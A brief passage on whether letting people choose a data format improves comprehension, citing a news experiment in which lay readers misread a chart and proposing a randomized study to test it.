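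Letting people choose a format avoids having to guess what suits them, but they may choose badly. Lay users in the news experiment would have picked the chart they misread. Researchers could test whether choice improves comprehension by asking everyone which format they prefer, giving half of them that format and the other half a different one, and then giving both groups the same quiz.
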